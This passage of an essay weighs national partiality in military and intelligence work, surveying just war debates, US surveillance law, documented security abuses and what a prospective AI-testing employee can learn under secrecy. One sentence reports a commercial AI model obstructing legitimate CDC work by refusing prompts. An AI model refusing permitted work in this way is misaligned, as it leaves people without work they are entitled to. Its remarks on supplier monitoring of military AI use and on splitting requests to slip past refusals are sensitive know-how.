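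But a strict ban on favouring compatriots when causing harm would have awkward results. Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, points out that a father may not kill one stranger to save five daughters. If the same rule governed armies, a state could hardly ever bomb a military target near civilians, even to save many more of its own people. Hurka thinks it matters whether the harm is intended or a side effect. Suppose a father can stop his daughter's attacker only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Hurka believes he may throw it, perhaps even if it will kill more than one bystander. A government may likewise give somewhat more weight to its own civilians than to foreign civilians whom it kills unintentionally, though less extra weight than in trade or immigration policy.

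Hurka admits that some will reject the grenade example, and Judith Jarvis Thomson, another moral philosopher, held that people may not kill a bystander even in defending themselves. Philosophers also dispute whether such examples are relevant. Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that a relationship may give people reasons to favour one another only in certain contexts. For instance, a person has reason to promote a colleague's interests at work but not the colleague's athletic ones. If nationality is restricted in this way, the fact that someone may not kill for a compatriot in ordinary life doesn't show that a soldier may not do so in war. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, relies instead on closer ties, arguing that the duty to protect loved ones from the severe harms of war can sometimes override the right to life of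 people whom an army must kill to win.

None of this justifies the lure. The father's grenade would work just as well if the bystander had stayed at home, but the analyst's plan works only because the gang has other hospitals to attack, so she is using their patients to draw the danger away. Hurka's permission fits a different plan better. Suppose her agency could disable the gang's servers, but some of them share a network with a clinic abroad, which would lose its records for a day. The harm to the clinic would be a side effect, and she could give her own country's patients some extra weight when deciding whether to accept it. She would still have to look for a safer way, such as luring the gang to a fake hospital network with no patients.

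She might reply that the gang would do the killing, not her. Hurka considers whether other people's wrongdoing reduces our responsibility for what follows. It can't always remove that responsibility entirely, or NATO could have challenged the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, knowing that nuclear war would follow, and blamed the whole catastrophe on Moscow. Hurka doesn't settle how large the reduction should be in less extreme cases. The analyst can't claim much of a reduction, because she is trying to get the gang to attack the neighbour.

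### Soldiers' lives and foreign civilians' lives

Armies face a version of the analyst's choice whenever they can make an attack safer for their soldiers by making it more dangerous for nearby civilians. After the Gaza war of 2008–09, four Israeli and American writers debated this choice in The New York Review of Books. Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Major General Amos Yadlin, then Israel's chief of military intelligence, had published an ethical doctrine for fighting terrorism. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer criticized it.

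Margalit and Walzer proposed that soldiers should take the same care with civilians, whoever they are. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* restates their rule as an instruction to commanders, who should treat the civilians at risk as if they were citizens of their own state when deciding how much unintended harm to accept. The rule covers only the risks that an attacking army imposes. In reply to a critic, Margalit and Walzer said that the United States is obliged to provide health care to Americans but not to Afghans. They also accepted that a state may risk soldiers to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did in the raid on Entebbe, without promising to do the same for citizens of other states.

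The dispute was partly about what an army must do to limit civilian deaths. Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, soldiers may attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, if they don't intend those deaths and the target is important enough. Walzer had added in 1977 that soldiers must also take steps to spare civilians, even at a cost to themselves. Kasher and Yadlin said that Israel had done this in Gaza with leaflets, non-lethal warning fire and more than 150,000 telephone calls, and that "cost" need not mean danger to soldiers. Margalit and Walzer answered that some people stay after a warning because they are old or sick, are looking after someone who is, or have nowhere to go. American forces learned this in Vietnam when they warned villagers to leave "free fire zones". An army therefore has to find out who is still there, which is usually dangerous.

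Kasher and Yadlin argue mainly from what a state owes its soldiers. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they describe a soldier as a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, who is entitled to ask what justifies the risk to his life. They think defending his fellow citizens justifies it, but protecting a terrorist's neighbours in territory his state doesn't effectively control does not, especially as the terrorists created the danger by hiding among them. They ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who chose to stay. Walzer (2016) replied that their position amounts to requiring "zero" additional risk from soldiers fighting in the conditions they describe.

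Kasher and Yadlin are right that states use soldiers too freely and that accounts of war often overlook this. But a soldier's claim is against the state that sent him, and it doesn't explain why a family in the next building should die in his place. Kasher and Yadlin also hold that international law and just war theory bind Israeli soldiers only as far as Israel imposes them. If that were true of every army, a government could free its soldiers from their duties to foreigners by repealing a few rules. Margalit and Walzer's rule has a drawback too, since an army that accepts more casualties may lose a war it ought to win.

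Some positions fall between the two. *Preferring One's Own Civilians* (2014), a law article, accepts some partiality but concludes that soldiers must bear at least a non-trivial risk to reduce harm to civilians, including foreign ones. Hurka compares all four pairs of people an army might have to weigh against each other.

| People the army saves | People it kills on the other side | Hurka's rough limit |
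|---|---|---|
| Its own soldiers | Soldiers | Almost any number |
| Its own civilians | Soldiers | Almost any number |
| Its own civilians | Civilians, as a side effect | Somewhat more than it saves |
| Its own soldiers | Civilians, as a side effect | About as many as it saves |

In the last row, the soldiers are compatriots, but they are also soldiers, many of whom volunteered for the danger, and these two considerations roughly cancel out. Even this fairly permissive limit counts against some recent campaigns. In 1999, NATO's aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet over Yugoslavia, where anti-aircraft fire couldn't reach them but they were less able to bomb accurately. Hurka finds it hard to believe that flying lower now and then would have led to more NATO deaths than it prevented among Yugoslavs. McMahan argues that any priority for an army's own soldiers could apply only to those fighting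 a just war.

An engineer who builds a targeting tool has to take a side in this dispute, often without noticing. Suppose the tool can either recommend an immediate strike or wait ten minutes for a second drone to check the building for families, but waiting leaves a patrol exposed. Whoever sets the default decides how much danger to shift from the soldiers to the families in every later strike where nobody changes it.

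### Unequal protection from surveillance

American surveillance law favors Americans. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches of Americans' communications but gives almost no protection to foreigners abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. A court approves the general procedures once a year. Agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans, although they do collect Americans' messages to and from foreign targets. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, covers much of the spying that agencies do abroad without court approval.

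Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, narrowed the gap. It requires electronic spying to be necessary and proportionate whatever the target's nationality, and it created a way for people in approved countries to complain. The order was still in force in March 2026, but Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, thought it unclear how much protection it could offer under the Trump administration. Section 702 was due to expire the following month unless Congress renewed it.

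Anthropic drew a similar line in February 2026, during its contract dispute with the Department of War, when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI could automatically combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. In the same statement, he supported using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions".

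Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, objects that this leaves everyone else exposed. OpenAI, which took over the military work, also promised safeguards specifically for US citizens. American law permits extensive surveillance of foreigners, so a promise to stay within the law protects them very little. Irion made the same point about ordinary wiretapping in 2009, and Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that American agencies were using these powers. Other countries seem poorly prepared to resist, and Irion doubts that contract terms would restrain an army. She wants binding international rules and, until they exist, wants Europe to insist on the same safeguards for Europeans' data as for Americans'.

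Defenders of the unequal rule can reply that a state has far more power over its own citizens. The American government can arrest a journalist in Ohio, audit her taxes and prosecute her sources, but it can do little to a journalist in Lyon. Mass surveillance at home could also help a government cripple the opposition and stay in office, and voters could then no longer stop its abuses at home or abroad. This is a good reason for special protection against domestic surveillance.

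It is a weaker reason for leaving foreigners with almost no protection, because governments have power over them too. A government can refuse a foreigner a visa, freeze her bank account, pass her messages to the police in her own country, or kill her with a drone. She cannot vote it out, and she will rarely get a hearing in its courts. Some states have great power over people who aren't their citizens. Irion mentions the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store and analyse millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. If power is what matters, those Palestinians need at least as much protection as Israelis do. Kasher and Yadlin's own principle, that a state is responsible for everyone under its effective control, supports the same conclusion wherever Israel has that control.

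Goodin's argument also counts against the unequal rule. The argument would allow each state to concentrate on its own citizens' privacy if every person had a state able to protect it, but few governments can keep the NSA out of their citizens' messages. Friendly states could even make this division of responsibility useless to their own people by spying freely on each other's citizens and swapping the results.

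The danger Amodei describes, an AI system that assembles a full picture of a person's life, is much the same for someone in Lagos as for someone in Chicago. Partiality can justify stricter rules at home, such as a warrant for each target, and looser ones abroad, where a court order may be impractical. It doesn't justify collecting everything about a foreign population simply because the law allows it. A company that wanted a more defensible limit could support spying on particular foreign officials, soldiers and suspected attackers while refusing mass surveillance of ordinary people in any country.

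### Workers who serve a state that is not theirs

Most American government jobs in this field are closed to foreigners, but AI companies can employ them to work on products the government buys. Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary visa works at a Californian company whose models American intelligence agencies use. Section 702 does not let the agencies target her while she is in California. If she visits her parents in India, the agencies could lawfully target her there, using the models she helped to build.

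An official who moved to America from India has fewer grounds than her American colleagues for putting Americans first, because she shares little of their history. Gratitude and fair play may give her some reason, since they depend on benefits and cooperation, not birth, and she may have studied in America and relied on its institutions for years. But by the same reasoning she owes a good deal to India, which gave her a language and an education before she left.

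McMahan favours the liberal view that, outside the family, ties people choose freely are a better basis for partiality than ties of birth. Many people think instead that birth decides the matter. McMahan recalls an Agatha Christie heroine who has no pity or admiration for a captured Nazi spy, because the spy was English by birth and Germany "wasn't her country". Yet nobody calls Einstein a traitor for helping the United States defeat the Nazis. The Einstein example may be persuasive in large part because the Nazi government was evil, however. An engineer who left a peaceful democracy and built tools for spying on its people would be harder to excuse, even if she had chosen her new country sincerely.

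Goodin would give her nationality less weight than her job, just as a lifeguard from another town has the same duties as a local one. If her company assigns her to protect American hospitals, she may attend to them first, as any colleague would. But she may not treat the assignment as permission to harm people elsewhere, because the general duties it derives from are also owed to them. She is also freer than a citizen to refuse. International law has long allowed states to conscript their own citizens but generally not foreigners, although Goodin notes that the United States made permanent residents liable to the draft.

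A foreign worker needs reasons that don't depend on belonging to the state she serves. She can easily justify fixing a flaw in hospital software, and may as easily justify helping to stop an unjust attack. It is much harder for her to justify a tool that protects American soldiers by putting more foreign civilians at risk. Her American colleagues can appeal to partiality to defend that tool, but the limits on causing harm still apply and leave them little more room than she has.

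## Harms done in the name of national security

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have repeatedly broken even the loose limits that defenders of national partiality accept, against their own citizens as well as foreigners. So a job applicant needs to know what these institutions have done with their powers as well as what they are entitled to do. Inquiries and scholars have documented the five episodes described here well enough to show how things went wrong. Four are American, partly because the United States has investigated its own agencies and published much of what it found, while China has no comparable record of doing so.

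### Spying on Americans

In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated how American intelligence agencies had treated Americans. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes programmes that began with the limited aim of countering real threats, including Soviet spies and terrorist bombings, but went on to collect information about huge numbers of law-abiding people. FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. Three telegraph companies secretly handed over millions of private telegrams to the NSA. The FBI at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

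The FBI investigated the NAACP, the country's best-known civil rights organisation, for more than 25 years to find out whether it had Communist connections. A report from the first year found that the organisation tended to "steer clear" of them. Army agents attended a Halloween party for primary school children in Washington because they suspected that a local dissident might turn up. Tom Charles Huston, who had coordinated a 1970 plan for more illegal spying, told the committee how agencies could slide from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and then to the kid with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker.

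Some agents set out to harm people as well as watch them. From late 1963 until Martin Luther King's death in 1968, the FBI tried to destroy him as a leader. It bugged his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release the tape unless he killed himself. In Chicago, it sent a gang leader an anonymous letter claiming that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, hoping he would retaliate.

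Senior officials also exaggerated the threat. The FBI's intelligence division at first judged that Communist attempts to influence the civil rights movement had been an "obvious failure". J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, later told Congress that the influence was "vitally important", although the facts had not changed significantly.

The spying achieved little for its size. Congress's auditors estimated that only about 230 of the FBI's 17,528 investigations of individuals in 1974, or 1.3%, led to a conviction. An investigation can help prevent an attack without leading to a trial, but the auditors found that only about 2% gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The FBI objected that these figures left out investigations of groups. The auditors replied that they had sampled those files too, and that the FBI had generally not learned of planned violence in advance.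 After the inquiry, Congress created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it required agencies to get warrants from a special court for most national security wiretaps inside the country.

### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific, between 1946 and 1958, as it competed with the Soviet Union. Their combined explosive power equaled that of one Hiroshima bomb every day for nearly 20 years, according to the UN human rights office's history and legal assessment, *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024). From 1947, the United States administered the islands for the United Nations and had a duty to protect the islanders' health, which made it their assigned protector, in Goodin's terms.

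In 1946, American officials asked the people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind and to end all world wars", having already announced Bikini as their "final choice". The officials moved 167 people to another atoll, where the islanders reportedly starved, and later to a small island with no lagoon for fishing. In 1968, the government declared Bikini habitable again, and some families returned. Radioactive caesium built up in their bodies, and they had to leave again in 1978.

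The worst exposure came from the Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the largest hydrogen bomb test the United States ever conducted. Fallout drifted over inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in it as if it were snow. The government took two to three days to evacuate three atolls. It knew that people on a fourth, Ailuk, would receive more than the permitted dose, but never evacuated them because the effort seemed "too great" compared with the risk to their health. About 665 islanders received excessive doses.

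American doctors studied islanders exposed to radiation while treating them. The study's directive told staff to discuss its purpose and findings only with people who had a "need to know", according to documents described by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. In 1957, the American government sent the people of Rongelap Atoll home, calling the atoll "perfectly safe" and noting that their return would provide valuable data on radiation in human beings. The islanders asked to leave in 1985 because they feared the radiation. In 1995, an American advisory committee concluded that nobody appeared to have sought the islanders' consent to tests or treatment.

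Scientists have projected that fallout will cause about 170 cancers among 24,783 Marshallese, in addition to the roughly 10,600 expected without it. The harm is greater than the cancer figures alone indicate, because whole atolls were also lost. Most people from Bikini still have no safe home to return to.

A tribunal assessed the damage from US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands at more than $2.3 billion, but the United States had provided only a $150 million fund to pay for it. Briscoe (2025) reports that the fund ran out by 2009 and that nobody has received full compensation. The US government says it has given affected communities about $850 million in total. It regards the 1986 agreement that created the fund as a full settlement and says that radiation levels are now within international safety limits. American and Marshallese officials still meet every year to discuss the tests'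 effects (Nuclear News, *DOE meeting focuses on Marshall Islands' legacy activity*, 2025).

Deterring a Soviet attack didn't require leaving people on Ailuk or sending the Rongelapese back to a contaminated atoll, even if the tests themselves helped to deter one. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, had questioned the need for the 1946 tests because he thought laboratory methods would yield more useful information.

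### Overthrowing foreign governments

During the Cold War, the United States also tried to replace foreign governments, mostly in secret. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke compiled a dataset of these attempts from archives for *Covert Regime Change* (2018). According to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book, the dataset contains 70 cases between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them covert. The covert methods in the book include assassinating a leader, sponsoring a coup and secretly helping dissidents.

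O'Rourke sorts the operations by the security interest behind them. Some targeted a current military rival or its alliance. Others were preventive, meant to stop a country from doing something in future, such as joining a rival alliance. The rest aimed to keep a country subordinate. Defence against attack, the usual just cause for war, applies to few of the preventive operations and hardly any of those meant to keep a country subordinate.

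The operations often failed even by their sponsors' own standards. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2019) recounts O'Rourke's findings that covert attempts failed "more than 60 percent of the time" and that most did not stay secret. Scholars in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security, praised her evidence. Of the five bodies of evidence, hers is the most useful for judging a whole type of work, because she looked for every attempt, not just the scandals. Still, her dataset could not include operations that left no open records.

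Her count covers operations, and counting their victims would be far harder. In 1954, for example, the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, whom American officials saw as an opening for Communism. A civil war began six years later and lasted until 1996. A truth commission estimated that more than 200,000 people died or disappeared, most of them at the hands of the state. The coup contributed to the war, but nobody can say how many of the victims would have lived without it.

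### The CIA's secret prisons

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and anthrax letters began arriving a week later. Officials expected more attacks. In the foreword to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), Senator Dianne Feinstein recalled how immediate the danger felt and asked readers to treat that fear as a warning rather than an excuse.

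The CIA set up secret prisons abroad, where it held at least 119 people. It used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel* (2014). Interrogators waterboarded their first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, 83 times and shut him in cramped boxes for nearly 300 hours. They kept one prisoner awake for up to 180 hours. Guards left another mostly naked and chained to a concrete floor, and he died in November 2002, apparently of cold.

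The CIA held 119 prisoners, according to its own records, but its leaders told other officials that it had held 98. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the government's own standard for detention. They included an "intellectually challenged" man whom the CIA held to make a relative talk, according to PBS's *The CIA Torture Report*.

Feinstein presented the committee's findings in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). Her staff checked 20 cases in which the CIA claimed that its interrogation techniques had produced unique information that stopped a plot or led to a capture. In every case, the information was available from another source, it had played no part in the result, or the plot was not a real threat. The CIA had also known better, having told the same committee in 1989 that inhumane techniques would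 "probably result in false answers".

The CIA disputed the committee's conclusions in 18 of the 20 cases, according to Fortune's *Senate torture report describes CIA interrogation program* (2014). Six of the committee's seven Republicans said they had "no doubt" that the detention programme saved lives, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. The committee's staff could not interview CIA employees, who faced a criminal investigation at the time, so they relied on more than six million pages of records and on transcripts of the CIA's own interviews.

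Some of this disagreement comes from treating detention and torture as the same thing. Holding and questioning members of al-Qaeda could have produced useful intelligence even if hurting them did not. According to Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture*, John Brennan, then the CIA's director, acknowledged that the agency had not concluded that the harsh techniques themselves produced critical intelligence. So detention may have saved lives, but there is very little evidence that torture was necessary. President Obama ended the programme by executive order in 2009.

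### South Africa's Project Coast

South Africa's army started a secret chemical and biological weapons programme in 1981, when the apartheid government was fighting in Angola and facing growing resistance at home. The programme, called Project Coast, ran until 1993. According to *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995* (Gould, 2006), the army wanted protective equipment for its troops in Angola, new agents for irritating or incapacitating people at home and abroad, and weapons for secretly assassinating opponents of apartheid. The physician Wouter Basson drove the programme and reported to a military management committee.

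An engineer who designed a better gas mask for Project Coast would have had a purely defensive job in a programme that also developed ways to murder dissidents. Nobody has established how many people its products harmed. The poisoning of Frank Chikane, a church leader and opponent of apartheid, shows how such weapons could be used. In 1989, members of the security police put poison on his clothes, and he nearly died. A former police minister pleaded guilty to attempted murder in 2007.

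Most of what outsiders know about Project Coast came out after apartheid ended, through South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission and Basson's criminal trial, which ended in his acquittal in 2002. *Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002) reconstructs the programme from the trial evidence and many interviews. Its publisher, a UN institute, presents it as a warning about chemical and biological weapons without "adequate supervision". A military committee did supervise Basson on paper, so formal supervision is not enough.

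### How security programmes turn abusive

These programmes differed greatly in size and purpose, but several followed a similar course. Officials faced a frightening threat, often a real one, and gave a secretive group unusual freedom to deal with it. The people overseeing the work wanted it to succeed or relied on that group for information. The programme then spread to people who posed little or no threat, and the public learned the details years later.

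| Programme | Who checked it | Did it expand? | When a detailed public account appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic spying | Mostly the agencies themselves | Yes, from spies and violent groups to peaceful critics | 1975–76, after decades |
| Marshall Islands tests | A UN council that accepted American assurances | Yes, from testing bombs to studying exposed people | Gradually, with a major inquiry in 1995 |
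| Covert regime change | Varied between operations | Not a single programme | Varied, though most operations leaked |
| CIA detention | Justice Department lawyers, whom the CIA misinformed | Partly | 2014, 12 years after the first interrogations |
| Project Coast | A military committee | Unclear | Late 1990s, after the government had fallen |

The Marshall Islands tests differ from this pattern in that the displacement was public. In 1954 and again in 1956, islanders asked the United Nations to stop the tests. American representatives assured the Trusteeship Council that they were taking every precaution, the council accepted this, and the United States carried out 49 more tests after the second petition. Publicity did not help the islanders, who had no vote and no court that would hear them. But the medical research and much of the radiation data were secret, and the Public Interest Declassification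 Board (2022) was still advising Congress on how to review records of the tests.

The CIA's prison programme also grew less than people often assume. The agency captured 113 of its 119 prisoners between 2002 and 2004, and the programme then shrank. However, the CIA began using force on more types of prisoner. Officials had justified coercion as a way to stop imminent attacks, but the Senate committee never found a case in which it had stopped one. Analysts ordered harsh treatment because they believed, often wrongly, that prisoners were withholding information.

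Governments also do some of this harm openly. During the Second World War, the United States locked up 120,000 Japanese Americans under public orders, one of the worst violations of civil liberties in American history. Elected leaders and much of the public supported it. The Church Committee noted that the government acted over the objections of military intelligence and of Hoover, whose FBI later persecuted King.

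Still, secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The Church Committee pointed out that the internees knew what the government was doing to them and could challenge it in court. But a woman whose marriage broke up after an anonymous letter from the FBI had no reason to suspect the government. Secrecy also protected the CIA's programme from a likely critic inside the government, since the agency at first didn't tell Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about it because officials feared he would "blow his stack".

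### What security work has achieved

Besides abuses, the Church Committee described cases in which FBI informants prevented serious violence. One informant reported a plan to ambush police officers and revealed where the plotters kept dynamite. Two others learned at a meeting that people were planning to blow up two city blocks. In another case, the Secret Service asked the FBI to check people who wanted press passes for a foreign leader's visit. A name in the files led to a search, which uncovered weapons and a plot to assassinate the leader. The committee recommended narrowing intelligence work rather than abolishing it.

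Reading German messages in the Second World War was among the greatest documented successes. Polish mathematicians first broke the Enigma cipher machine in the 1930s, and British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on their work. The British read orders to German submarines, which helped the navy steer convoys of food and weapons around the submarines. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years. That estimate depends on guesses about how the war would otherwise have gone, but even a few months would have saved a great many lives, including German ones.

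Other security work has made nuclear weapons less likely to explode by accident or without permission. In 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Several safety devices on one of them failed, and a single switch helped prevent a nuclear explosion. The following year, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a rogue officer or a thief could not use them. Engineers with security clearances designed these safeguards, which protected everyone living near the bombs and anyone a stolen weapon might have killed.

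Inspectors and intelligence analysts have also made disarmament possible. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles as each country's inspectors watched the other. By contrast, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret germ weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. An official who improves inspection can therefore help people in both countries.

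An institution's good work doesn't cancel its abuses, so the convoys that reached Liverpool in 1941 don't make up for the death of a prisoner who froze in 2002. But the successes count against the view that security institutions always do more harm than good, and they suggest that the type of work matters a lot. Wartime codebreaking against an aggressor has a much better record than covert regime change, even though secret agencies did both.

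### What a job applicant can infer

An applicant can't calculate what share of national security programmes do serious harm, because governments keep secret both the total number of programmes and an unknown number of the harmful ones. She therefore can't use that share to estimate the chance that the programme she joins will do serious harm.

The same public record can be consistent with very different numbers of abuses and successes. Suppose the public knows about 20 serious abuses and 10 great successes at some agency. If half of the abuses and a tenth of the successes have come to light, the agency was responsible for 40 abuses and 100 successes. If instead a tenth of the abuses and half of the successes have come to light, it was responsible for 200 abuses and 20 successes.

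The public record probably leaves out both successes and harms. Inquiries usually follow scandals, so they rarely examine programmes that worked. Agencies also hide successes to protect their methods, so Bletchley Park's achievements stayed largely secret for about 30 years after the war. But they hide harms too. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. In America, the CIA destroyed videotapes of its interrogations in 2005, shortly after its lawyers raised concerns that Congress might find out about them.

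Agencies often tell critics that their successes must stay secret. That is sometimes true, but an applicant has reason to be cautious about accepting it. The CIA made some of its claims about the value of torture only in classified settings, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that those claims were inaccurate, as were the public ones. A new employee who is told about an impressive secret success is therefore hearing a claim that few outsiders have been able to check.

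Even complete records would not give a single rate of harm, because there is no sensible way to add up harms as different as an opened letter, drownings in a convoy and the loss of an atoll. A rate of harm for programmes would also be a poor guide to what any one employee will do. Feinstein thought that perhaps 40 to 50 people made the decisions about CIA detention, at an agency with thousands of employees. Most recruits would never have worked directly on detention, although some might have supported it without knowing.

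Some of this evidence is old, and Congress has tightened the rules since the 1970s, which is a reason to expect fewer abuses of the same kind. However, the CIA detention programme began 25 years after the Church Committee finished its work, and the agency's inspector general complained in 2005 that each generation of officers had to "improvise anew". AI may also remove a practical limit on surveillance. The FBI needed people to read its files on half a million subjects, but a model could read every message those people sent.

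An applicant in Beijing or Moscow has even less evidence to judge by. If no parliament, court or newspaper has exposed abuses at her agency, that may only mean that nobody could. She would be wrong to conclude that her own government behaves better than the American one just because she has read more about American crimes.

The record is more useful for recognising a dangerous programme than for calculating how many there are. A feature is a warning sign only if harmful programmes have it more often than decent ones. Suppose an applicant initially thinks that 10% of programmes like hers will do serious wrong, and that 80% of harmful programmes and 20% of decent ones let the people running them judge their own results. If she learns that hers does, she should raise her estimate to about 31%. If 80% of decent programmes also allowed self-judgement, her estimate should stay at 10%. Secrecy alone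 is therefore a weak sign, since a decent programme such as Bletchley Park can be as secret as a harmful one such as the CIA's prisons.

Nobody has measured these percentages, because historians have studied scandals much more closely than programmes that went well. The argument for particular warning signs rests instead on how they led to harm. In the CIA programme, two contract psychologists helped to interrogate prisoners, judged whether they were fit for more interrogation, and evaluated the programme. The CIA paid them and their company more than $80 million. Almost anyone in that position would find it hard to report that the techniques did not work.

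It is just as worrying when no evidence can clear a target, because the investigation then never has to end. When an FBI field office concluded that one of King's advisers was not a Communist sympathiser, headquarters told it to keep investigating, because there was no "substantial evidence that he is anti-Communist" either. The same danger arises when officials define a threat so broadly that it covers ordinary disagreement or competition. Trump's June memorandum comes uncomfortably close to doing this when it directs intelligence agencies to study foreign AI policies that threaten American "strategic competitiveness".

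An employee can also learn something important about her agency, whatever its official rules say, by noticing whether her colleagues discuss legality or only the risk of exposure. CIA officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but they discussed its "flap potential", meaning the embarrassment if the public found out. The man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years said he had never heard anyone there, himself included, ask whether a plan was lawful or moral.

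The security engineer considering a government job testing AI models can look for some of these signs before she has a clearance by asking who outside the agency sees the test results, whether anyone independent can challenge them, and what finding would make the agency stop using a model. These questions matter more given the federal testing centre's decision to stop publishing research and to report informally to White House staff. That decision doesn't show that the centre is doing anything wrong, since publishing a working method of attack could hurt people. But an agency can keep the attack secret and still tell her who is allowed to check its work. If nobody can name such a person, that is a better reason to decline the job than any estimate based on the agency's past.

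## What secrecy keeps workers from knowing and saying

An engineer who takes the testing job may never find out what her government does with her results. Some of her work would probably be classified, which would limit what she and her colleagues could tell each other.

### Need-to-know and the division of tasks

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how badly its release could damage national security. To get a clearance, the engineer has to describe her past, her finances and her foreign contacts, and investigators check what she says. A Top Secret clearance makes her eligible to see Top Secret documents, but whoever holds a document must also decide that she needs it. Agencies put their most sensitive programmes in separate compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and outsiders might not know that a compartment exists.

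Secrecy rules limit what one spy or careless employee can give away, but they also let people work without knowing what their work is for. During the Second World War, young women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, watched dials and turned knobs to keep the needles in range. They were enriching uranium for the atomic bomb, and most learned this only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

AI work is as easy to divide. Suppose the tester shows that a model can get from a hospital's public website into its patient records in 40 minutes. One reader of her report sends it to the software's manufacturer, who repairs the flaw. Another, in a compartment she has never heard of, uses the method against a hospital abroad. She hears only about the repair and reasonably concludes that her work protects patients. Asking about other uses may not help, because a security officer would refuse to answer, whether those uses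 were harmful or not.

### What an AI supplier can see

Companies that sell AI to the military may know no more than the tester. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest public account of this. In August, the court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic after their contract dispute. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

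Anthropic supplied the military with a special model, Claude Gov. Its usage restrictions allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called these restrictions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or the risk scores a monitoring program gave them, and the program couldn't block anything. Once the model was running on government systems, the company couldn't alter it or shut it down.

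These facts helped Anthropic in court, because the government had claimed it could disable the model during a military operation. But they also mean Anthropic would have had little chance of noticing if the military broke its promise. Asking questions was also risky. In a remark to another supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the model's use in one operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but a senior official still cited the remark when he argued that Anthropic was a threat.

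A usage restriction of this kind still gives an official a written rule to point to if his boss tells him to ignore it, and it lets the company end the contract or sue if it learns of a breach. But the company would probably learn of a breach only from an investigation or a leak, because even its engineers inside the NSA can't describe classified operations to managers who lack clearances.

Training a model to refuse certain requests gives more protection, because the training still affects the model inside a classified network. In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model obstructed legitimate work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by refusing some prompts, until the company helped to fix the problem. Refusals can therefore have a real effect, but they are less likely to stop domestic surveillance, because an operator can ask a model to match 200 phone numbers to 200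 addresses without saying whose they are.

A company could instead insist that an inspector with a security clearance check the military's records and say publicly whether the military had kept to the contract, without describing any operation. The inspector would find an "all lawful uses" clause harder to apply, because the government can interpret the law in secret.

### Lawful ways to object

American intelligence employees can report wrongdoing to a supervisor, to an inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, or to the congressional intelligence committees. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) describes a formal route to Congress for an "urgent concern", which includes a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a lie to Congress about one. The inspector general has 14 days to send a credible complaint to the head of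 the agency, who then has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

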